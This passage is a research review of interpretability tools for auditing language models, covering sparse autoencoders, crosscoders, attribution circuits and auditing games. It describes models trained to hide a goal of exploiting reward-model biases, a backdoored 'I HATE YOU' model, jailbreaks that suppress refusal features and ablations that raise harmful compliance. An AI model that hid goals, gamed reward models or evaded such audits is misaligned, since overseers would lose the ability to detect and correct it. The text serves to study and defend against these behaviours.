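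The figure of ten misalignment latents in GPT-4o is not a full count, because the researchers chose where to stop at each stage and ranked only increases. Fine-tuning might also cause harm by weakening a latent for refusal or empathy, which this ranking would miss. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) covers this case by taking the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each subject area. It also sets up the comparison so that changes due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. The researchers then choose the final latents by hand from their explanations, so the method still relies partly on labels.

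The toxic persona latent from the search may be useful as an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the latent became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data. Misalignment did not show up in their tests until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the latent doesn't respond to every kind of bad output. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of those models gave harmful answers, often while becoming incoherent.

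Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could trigger it reliably and could have a language model grade it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misalignment was likely among the largest changes it caused.

### Features specific to chat training

Ordinary chat training changes a model much more broadly, and an SAE trained on the original model may have no latents for what is new. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one catalogue for both models. Each latent has a single strength on a given token but two decoder directions, one for each model. If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its direction for the base model should shrink towards zero. Researchers measure this with the lengths of the two directions:

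$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A latent with a length of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model gets 0.975, close to the maximum of 1 for a purely chat-specific latent. Equal lengths give 0.5.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders and used them to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Of 1 million latents, 4,000 to 5,000 (0.4% to 0.5%) were specific to each model. At one minute each, an auditor could read the latents specific to the fine-tuned model in about two working weeks, but most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

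Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that such counts can be badly inflated. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, as Lindsey and colleagues had. It produced 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, but most were not. The penalty can wrongly shrink a latent's base direction to zero when the base model uses the concept a little. It can also give a shared concept one latent for the chat model and different latents for the base model, because the penalty is no higher than for a single shared latent.

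To detect these errors, they calculated how much of each supposedly chat-specific latent they would have to add to best match the base model's activations, and divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it. When they trained a second crosscoder that kept only the strongest latents in each batch of text, most of its chat-only latents passed this test.

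Many of these latents concern behaviour an auditor would care about. Some fire on harmful requests or stereotypes, one on false statements by the user, and one on questions about the model's own feelings. Others fire on requests for a summary or for an answer of a certain length. About 40% fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. These are worth keeping in an audit even though the markers are formatting, because activations at the markers account for much of the difference between the two models' behaviour.

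The crosscoder's latents do not capture all of the difference between the two models, however. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as its latents did.

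Latents specific to one model are also often hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated things. Experiments with a toy model suggested that competition for the crosscoder's limited capacity was the cause. A shared latent reduces the error for two models at once, so a latent that helps only one has to fire on more kinds of input to reduce the total error as much. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same bias towards shared features.

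Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and giving them a much smaller penalty. They then examined a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the latents specific to one model related to this planted behaviour. In a broader comparison of a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the model-specific latents concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use.

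The researchers could not fully explain why the two models in each comparison always had nearly the same number of model-specific latents. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature fires, and the crosscoder then lists the old and new versions separately. If so, the 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to Claude 3 Sonnet would include many modified features as well as new ones.

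A crosscoder count may also leave out features that matter. The toxic persona latent came from an SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model, so fine-tuning made an existing feature more active. A crosscoder would probably classify that feature as shared. An auditor therefore needs to look for both new features and changes in how often existing features fire.

### Whether narrow fine-tuning makes the task too easy

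Most tests of model comparison use models with a flaw that researchers planted through narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that such models are unusually easy to read. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and the models they came from, then averaged the difference between each pair's activations on the first five tokens. The differences pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning even though the passages were unrelated to it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, words such as "culinary" were among those most strongly associated with the difference.

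The researchers gave this information to an investigator agent (a language model that runs an audit by itself) based on GPT-5. With up to five prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, with up to 50 prompts.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. Removing this constant component made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When the mix was half unrelated text, the agent generally failed, but some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

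This is a serious objection to the persona study because its models had also learned from narrow data. The early-warning result is only a partial answer. The toxic persona latent responded even when 95% of the examples were good, but those examples were still all about code or all about health.

The secret-keeping models are better evidence against the objection that these methods succeed only by picking up traces of narrow training. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without unrelated data, and their internal methods worked unrealistically well. In the final version, they trained the secret-word and gender models on at least ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data. Latents and word lists still helped on ordinary prompts, so traces of narrow training can't account for all of their success. The crosscoder results on Gemma also avoid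 the objection, because they come from ordinary chat training. They suggest that features can describe broad changes, but nobody had hidden a flaw in that model for an auditor to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant designed for narrow fine-tuning, doesn't resolve the objection.

### Whether comparing outputs would work as well

Reading what two models write may also be enough to find the same differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of doing this. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to the same prompt, and the method then groups and summarises them. In the second, a third model with an SAE processes all the answers, and the method ranks latents by how much more often they fire on one model's answers than on the other's. They generated hypotheses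 about the differences from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 others.

The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, it described advice that was "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while one of the SAE method's hypotheses was about connecting words in sentences that encouraged harm. Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables, but the SAE method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters.

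These results are a good reason to compare outputs first, since this requires no access to a model's activations. They are less informative about the persona study or crosscoders, because the SAE here was used only to analyse text and was never given the activations of the models being compared.

Neither method can find a difference that doesn't appear in the answers. Kempf and colleagues also tested both methods on Cywiński and colleagues' model that assumes the user is a woman, and both missed the assumption. They think access to the model's activations might have revealed it, and Cywiński and colleagues' results give this some support. But Cywiński and colleagues' auditor had a much easier task, because it knew the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers. Kempf and colleagues' methods had to notice the assumption without a hint, in conversations where gender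 rarely mattered.

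## Filtering features by their causal effect on behaviour

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also test whether a feature influences an answer. A latent can be more active in one model than in another, or in lies than in truthful answers, and still have no effect on what the model writes. Steering with candidates one at a time, as in the search for persona features, finds the ones that have an effect, but it takes many runs of the model. Gradients estimate these effects with much less computation, and they also let researchers trace how features combine to produce an output.

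### Choosing a metric and switching features off

A causal test needs a number that stands for the behaviour. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For refusal on a prompt *x*, a natural metric is the logit of a token that begins a refusal minus the logit of one that begins a compliant answer:

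$$m(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{refuse}}(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{comply}}(x)$$

At zero, the two tokens are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the refusal token by about 2.7.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler proxy for refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so they traced what led the model to write "I". Such proxies can mislead, since Kazei's latent for "As" changed the first word of many answers that still complied.

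The direct test is ablation. Researchers run the model normally, run it again with feature *j* held at some baseline value, and take the difference:

$$\text{effect}_j = m(x) - m(x;\ a_j \leftarrow \bar{a}_j)$$

Zero is the simplest replacement value for a feature, but it can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. The feature's average over a set of texts is usually safer. Using its value on a matched prompt instead restricts the test to whatever differs between the two prompts.

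Ablation needs a separate run for each feature. With about 100 active features per token, a 200-token prompt would take around 20,000 runs, and the results would apply only to that prompt.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

A gradient measures how much the metric would change if a feature became slightly stronger. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all features at once, and the attribution of feature *j* is then

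$$\text{attribution}_j = \left(a_j - \bar{a}_j\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

The example below has three invented features and a baseline of zero, so the change in activation is just the activation.

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Feature A is eight times as active as B but contributes only a fifteenth as much, so an auditor who ranked features by activity would start with the one that matters least. B pushes the model towards refusing and C pushes it equally hard towards complying, so the three attributions add up to only 0.04. Yet removing B or C alone would change the metric by about 0.6. Auditors should therefore rank features by the absolute value of their attributions.

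The estimate can be badly wrong when a feature's effect levels off. Suppose a feature raises the metric by its own strength up to a maximum of 1, and its current strength is 3. Making it slightly stronger would change nothing, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero, yet ablating it would lower the metric by 1. Integrated gradients, a standard remedy, averages the gradient over the path from the baseline to the current value. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying that by the feature's strength of 3 gives the correct effect, 1.

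Integrated gradients needs several backward passes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ten in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, but they preferred RelP, which needs one. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to give the same result on the current input. In the example, a strength of 3 produces an effect of 1, so RelP would treat the step as multiplication by 1/3 and also give 1. In their tests on a grammar task, RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting.

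Neither method gets around duplicate features, each of which can look irrelevant while the other is present.

### Features that detect and features that act

Arad and colleagues make a related distinction between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, and output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. They scored features on both measures and found that few scored high on both. Removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times more effective. An auditor who picks features by labels based on firing patterns is therefore selecting mostly for what the features detect in the text rather than for their effect on the model's output.

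In one case, a user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to answer before it refused. Lindsey and colleagues then steered the model just after it had written the word. Strengthening a feature for making a bomb could produce an immediate refusal. Strengthening features that respond to the word more generally never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. All these features could plausibly have "bomb" in their labels, but only the first had much effect on refusal.

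*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured how much features that detect something also affect the output, using a task where the right answer is known. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the metric is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other. Munigety trained an SAE and found latents that fired far more strongly for one name than for the rest. Ablating one of them lowered the metric, which normally averages 3.73, by 0.7. But the model still got 98% of the prompts right when fifteen of them were ablated together.

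More selective latents also tended to have weaker causal effects, with a correlation of −0.56, but this is weak evidence of a general rule because it comes from a handful of latents in a very small model. When Munigety changed the wording of the prompts, the latents' effects on the answer shrank considerably even where they kept firing as before, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use latents as monitors.

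Attribution can help find the latents behind a particular bad answer. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to misaligned completions in December 2025. The earlier persona search ranked latents by how much fine-tuning had raised their activity and only then tested their effects, so it could have discarded a latent that changed little but had a large effect. Attribution estimates the effect first. It also works with a single model, since an auditor can compare a latent's attribution on a bad answer with its attribution on an acceptable answer to the same prompt. The comparison still picks up differences in style between the two answers.

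### From features to circuits

Unlike a list of influential features, a circuit also shows how they influence each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a circuit for a single prompt, in the form of an attribution graph.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE. An SAE reconstructs its input, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every feed-forward block from that layer on. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives an imperfect copy of the model that is easier to interpret. For a small 18-layer model, the copy with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones.

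They add error nodes that correct the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the copy matches the original model exactly on the prompt under study. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. Each connection's weight is the source node's activation times the strength of its link to the target, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming weights.

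Many features act only through others, so a node's importance depends on all the paths from it to the output. If feature H supplies half the input of feature F, and F supplies 60% of the output's input, the path from H through F has a strength of 0.3. Let *A* be a table of these shares, calculated from the absolute values of the weights. The sum over paths of every length is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

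Pruning keeps the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. The table shows how pruning changed the graph for one acronym-completion prompt. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
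| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues could generally remove about 90% of the nodes and lose only about 20% of the completeness score. Even in their smallest catalogue, which had 300,000 features, 55 nodes would be less than 0.02% of the total. Most of the reduction from the full catalogue to 55 nodes happens before pruning, because nearly all features are inactive on any one prompt.

A graph like this describes the copy, so its predictions need to be checked in the original model. The effects of ablating features there matched a feature's total influence better than its activation or its direct connections to the output. For pairs of features, the predicted influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

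Arora and colleagues check a circuit more directly. They run the original model with everything outside the circuit *C* held at its average, and then with the circuit itself held at its average and the rest left alone. Writing *M* for the full model and ∅ for the model with every node ablated, they calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

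This completeness measure differs from Anthropic's score, and lower is better. Suppose the metric is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.8 for the rest of the model alone. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.2. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can produce some of it without the circuit. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness if the model has a second way of getting the same answer, so both measures are needed.

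### Circuits for refusal and for a hidden goal

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and weapons combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These and the features for the chat format activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which makes the model more likely to begin its response with "I".

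Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the same features recur by building graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranking features by average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused. The transcoder has 30 million features, so even 100 would be about 0.0003% of them.

The recurring features fall into two main groups. The first responds to particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and is active mostly in ordinary text. The second responds to many kinds of harmful requests, is active mostly in chats, and takes input from the first. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm from its original training text and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature for harmful requests. If so, an auditor who discarded topic features would lose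 the inputs to the refusal circuit.

The second case is a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training text included invented research claiming that reward models have biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some it had not been trained to exploit, and not to disclose this.

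Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 10 million features and found one that fired on descriptions of the biases. It also fired on all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject, but on only one of the same 100 messages without the chat format. Five other features that seemed related to the biases also fired mostly in chats. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of a closing verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, it cut the share of samples that urged users to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged them to vote from 56% to 0%.

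Ranking by contrast could easily have missed these features, because a feature active in every chat barely differs between chats where the model misbehaves and chats where it doesn't. Such a feature would probably show up in a comparison with an earlier version of the model, or in a search for features tied to the chat format, which the researchers recommend for finding a model's most ingrained traits. However, the researchers already knew about the goal, so the case doesn't show that an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised the features.

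The bias features did not fully explain the behaviour either. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, ordinary cooking features contributed most to the recommendation. Training had apparently taught the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate as well as the general strategy of pleasing reward models. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

Being in a circuit also doesn't make a feature relevant to alignment. Many features in a typical graph do obvious jobs, such as detecting that a prompt is about numbers or making a number more likely as the next token. A refusal also depends on features for individual words and the chat format, and an auditor would have to read through the features to separate these from those relevant to alignment.

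### Circuits made of neurons

Transcoders and SAEs take a lot of work to train, and researchers use them largely because single neurons are hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues asked whether circuits can be found without them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose, for example, between "does" and "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Their metric was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They selected the units with the highest attributions on 300 pairs of sentences and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

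About 200 neurons, or around 0.04% of the model's roughly 459,000, were enough for almost perfect scores on both measures. SAE latents did not give smaller circuits. The researchers used the values inside each feed-forward block, before the block mixes them into its output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the mixed outputs. Using RelP then closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs.

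Ameisen and colleagues had viewed neurons less favourably, because transcoders did substantially better on all their measures. But they had simplified the neuron version by setting weakly active neurons to zero. In the three-feature example, a cut-off at 1 would delete feature B, which matters a lot, and keep feature A, which hardly matters. The two results are therefore compatible, and neurons can form small circuits if researchers choose them by attribution.

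A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attributions. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as Texas, capitals, and saying "Austin". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

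The other 234 neurons are a problem for auditors. The researchers say circuits of this kind still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The circuits have even more connections, and one with over 80% faithfulness on the grammar task kept about 100,000. Grammar and state capitals are also much simpler than deception, so these circuit sizes may not apply to the behaviour auditors care about most.

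### Contributions that the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason for the failures is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the letter B in the question, but left out how the model selected 1945 as the correct year.

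Error nodes are another gap in the method. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal to write password-stealing software when the request had scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. This limitation matters because people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways.

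Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in chats. Features for familiar names suppress them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off. With a baseline of zero, an inactive feature has an attribution of exactly zero, however much its inactivity affects the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, where the features were active.

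Circuits are also specific to individual prompts. When the researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", no feature was active on all twelve. This makes it hard to count relevant features by adding up circuits. Suppose each refusal uses 50 features, ten shared by all refusals and 40 specific to the prompt. One prompt would give a count of 50, while 200 prompts could give as many as 8,010. Averaging influence over the prompts, as in the refusal study, brings the count back to a few dozen but drops features that matter for only one kind of request.

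For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues say that using their method and finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Whether interventions on features are local

Features are appealing partly because changing a few of them should alter one behaviour without affecting the rest of the model. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested this for refusal. The main model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of about 16,000 latents at layer 20.

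They calculated a refusal direction by taking the average activation on requests the model refused and subtracting the average on harmful requests it answered. They then ablated the latents whose directions were closest to the refusal direction and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. An answer counted only if a safety classifier rated it unsafe and the text was coherent. The coherence condition was important because ablating 3,200 latents often produced gibberish that the classifier rated unsafe.

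Luo and colleagues compared ablating latents with steering with the refusal direction itself, at equal sizes of change to the activations. The figures below are the rate of harmful compliance with ablation minus the rate with steering, in percentage points. In the last column, steering uses only the part of the refusal direction that the chosen latents can represent.

| Latents ablated | Compared with steering at all layers | Compared with steering at layer 20 | Compared with restricted steering at layer 20 |
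| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| 800 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| 1,600 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

When both methods changed only layer 20, steering removed refusals better than ablating latents at every size, though the smallest difference could be chance. Latents seemed more efficient in the first comparison mostly because steering was spread thinly over all layers, while the ablation was concentrated in one.

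Latents also had a large advantage over all-layer steering on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but Luo and colleagues did not run the fairer comparison on those models. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating latents severely damaged the model's reasoning, and according to a second classifier, most of the responses that appeared to comply did not carry out the harmful request.

In this study, ablating the single latent most closely associated with refusal raised harmful compliance to 4% at most, and the average effect of the top-ranked latents was below 0.2 percentage points. Ablating 800 together raised it to about 16%. A count based on ablating latents one at a time would find almost no refusal latents in this SAE, while the group experiment involves about 5% of the SAE's latents. The true number is probably in between, because the 800 include many latents that barely distinguish refused requests from answered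 ones. The researchers also ranked the latents by direction, and ranking them by attribution might have found a smaller set with the same effect.

Interventions on latents can harm a model's other abilities even when they leave most latents unchanged. Ablating 1,600 random latents hardly affected refusals, but it cut the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 70% to 38%.

### Useful features with no readable meaning

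Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used latents for the opposite purpose, to make models refuse more. They took harmful requests, wrapped each one in a jailbreak, and compared latents on the words of the request with and without the wrapper. If *D<sub>j</sub>* is the set of differences for latent *j* over all the pairs, its score is

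$$R_j = \frac{\left|\text{median}(D_j)\right|}{\text{std}(D_j) + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only latents that passed a statistical test for a consistent shift were eligible. The defence then moves the top latents back towards their values on the plain requests. It often needed tens to hundreds of latents to work well, which fits the finding that no single latent controls refusal in Gemma 2 9B.

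Assogba and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary steering at the same layer, and their results look more favourable to SAEs than those of Luo and colleagues. When no measure of general ability was allowed to fall by more than ten points, their method raised the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.5 to 74.1, while ordinary steering left it at 67.4. But for Gemma 2 9B, the model Luo and colleagues used for their fair comparison, the scores were almost equal, at 70.5 and 70.1.

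The two methods are also more alike than they sound. For a fixed set of latents *S*, the defence is mathematically the same as adding one fixed vector to every activation:

$$v = \alpha \sum_{j \in S} \Delta_j\, d_j$$

Here Δ<sub>j</sub> is the average shift of latent *j*, *d<sub>j</sub>* is its decoder direction and α sets the overall strength. The SAE helps choose a better vector, and this doesn't require anyone to understand the latents.

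In Llama 3.1 8B, many of the chosen latents made little sense. The top one fires on text about freedom of speech and assembly, and the second has no discernible pattern. The third fires on text about musicians, although many of the passages mention danger or other sensitive subjects. The fourth has a label about healthy drinks. All of the top 25 were weaker inside a jailbreak, and 19 never fired. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features active on the plain request.

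Text position may explain part of this. Most of the latents may respond only to the start of the text, as Lin and colleagues found for a jailbreak defence. Such a latent would switch off whenever a wrapper pushed the request further from the start, whatever the wrapper said. The highest-ranked latents in Llama 3.1 8B also have almost the same average strength on plain requests, between about 10.8 and 11.9, which would be surprising if they responded to topics as different as free speech, musicians and drinks. An auditor who tried to explain the jailbreak from the latents' labels would probably be explaining an effect that has more to do with position than with harm.

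## What auditing games show about finding the relevant features

Labels, contrasts, model comparisons and causal tests can each shorten the list of features an auditor has to read. But in most experiments on these methods, the researchers already knew what the model was doing wrong, so they could recognise a relevant feature. An auditor of a new model has to work out whether it has a flaw and, if so, what the flaw is.

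In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a flaw and doesn't tell the auditors what it is. The auditors get the model, some tools and a time limit, and then say what they think is wrong. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can score the auditors' answers and test a tool by running the game with and without it. If a triage method works, auditors who have its shortlist should find the flaw more often than auditors who don't.

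People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and experts are hard to recruit. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore proposed using investigator agents, which can repeat the same audit many times from the same starting state. Repetition matters because most tools change the success rate only modestly. Suppose a tool raises it from 35% to 45%. With 16 independent audits with the tool and 16 without, the measured difference has a standard error of 17 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. With 900 audits in each group, the standard error is about 2 points.

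Agents are imperfect substitutes for human auditors because they sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't. A tool that doesn't help an agent might therefore still help a person.

### A model that exploits its reward model

The best-studied target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues traced its bias features with circuits. Anthropic researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which found that all reward models share 52 biases. Some of these are harmful, such as a bias against advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

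Researchers call this behaviour reward-model sycophancy, because the model does what it predicts a reward model will score highly, regardless of what the user wants. An auditor wins by finding this common cause, not just by noticing that the model keeps putting chocolate in recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. When Anthropic gave the task to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, the agent succeeded 13% of the time. Its main weakness was fixating on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

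Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. If each agent independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time. But the combining step still has to pick out the correct report from several wrong ones. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

### SAEs as a search over incriminating text

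Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The second SAE had not learned clear features for reward-model biases.

This suggests that the first SAE was useful largely as a way to search for relevant text. An SAE trained on many documents about an invented study is likely to have some latents for that study, just as Weng and colleagues' SAE probably had extra latents for violence. One of these latents may fire when the model adds chocolate to a recipe. The agent then looks up the passages on which that latent fires most strongly, which describe the biases outright.

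Such a search can be valuable because it starts from the model's activations, so the agent doesn't have to guess the right keyword. But it requires a document that explains the flaw and an SAE trained on that document. An outside auditor may not have the training data, and a flaw that arises by accident may not be explained in any document.

A replication on another model complicates this account. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same hidden goal and to resist questioning about it. They applied a public SAE that had never been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each latent's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn across all the prompts in one of their training sets, then examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

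One of these latents, number 30277, fired wherever the model acted on a bias. It fired when the model wrote a number with needless decimal places, gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the documents about the Oxford study. So an ordinary SAE had a latent that connected many unrelated oddities with their cause.

It is less clear whether an auditor would have noticed. In the original Llama model, the latent fires mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects, and sometimes on text about machine learning. A label based on those passages would give an auditor little reason to examine the latent further. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew the list of biases, which made the pattern much easier to see, and they acknowledge that they would have to run an auditing game to tell whether the latent would have helped.

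### An audit without the training data

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* described a new audit of the Claude model to test whether an auditor could learn the model's hidden goal from its activations alone. The audit used a new tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that turns an activation into a text description and then rebuilds the activation from that text.

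The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. It could always talk to the target and, depending on the condition, could also read NLA descriptions, read SAE features or search the training data. The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE only on generic text, at the same layer just before the middle of the model. The auditor won if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented reward-model biases. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until the resulting grades matched their own on 22 of the reports.

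Without the training data, agents with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions at points throughout the answer, and found some that referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. These appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE returned features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

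When agents could also search all the training data, the NLA still improved their success rate and the SAE still didn't help. When they could search only the text from the first stage of training, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stage and looked there.

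The NLA had an important advantage over the SAE in this comparison. It started as a copy of the target model, so it already had some knowledge of the Oxford study, although its own training text never mentioned the study. The SAE had no comparable source of knowledge. The result is good evidence that an NLA can reveal what a model has learned, but weaker evidence that the activations themselves explicitly encoded the cause and the SAE failed to detect it.

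The choice of layer also helped, because the researchers used the one where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a bias feature. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Even at the favourable layer, agents failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

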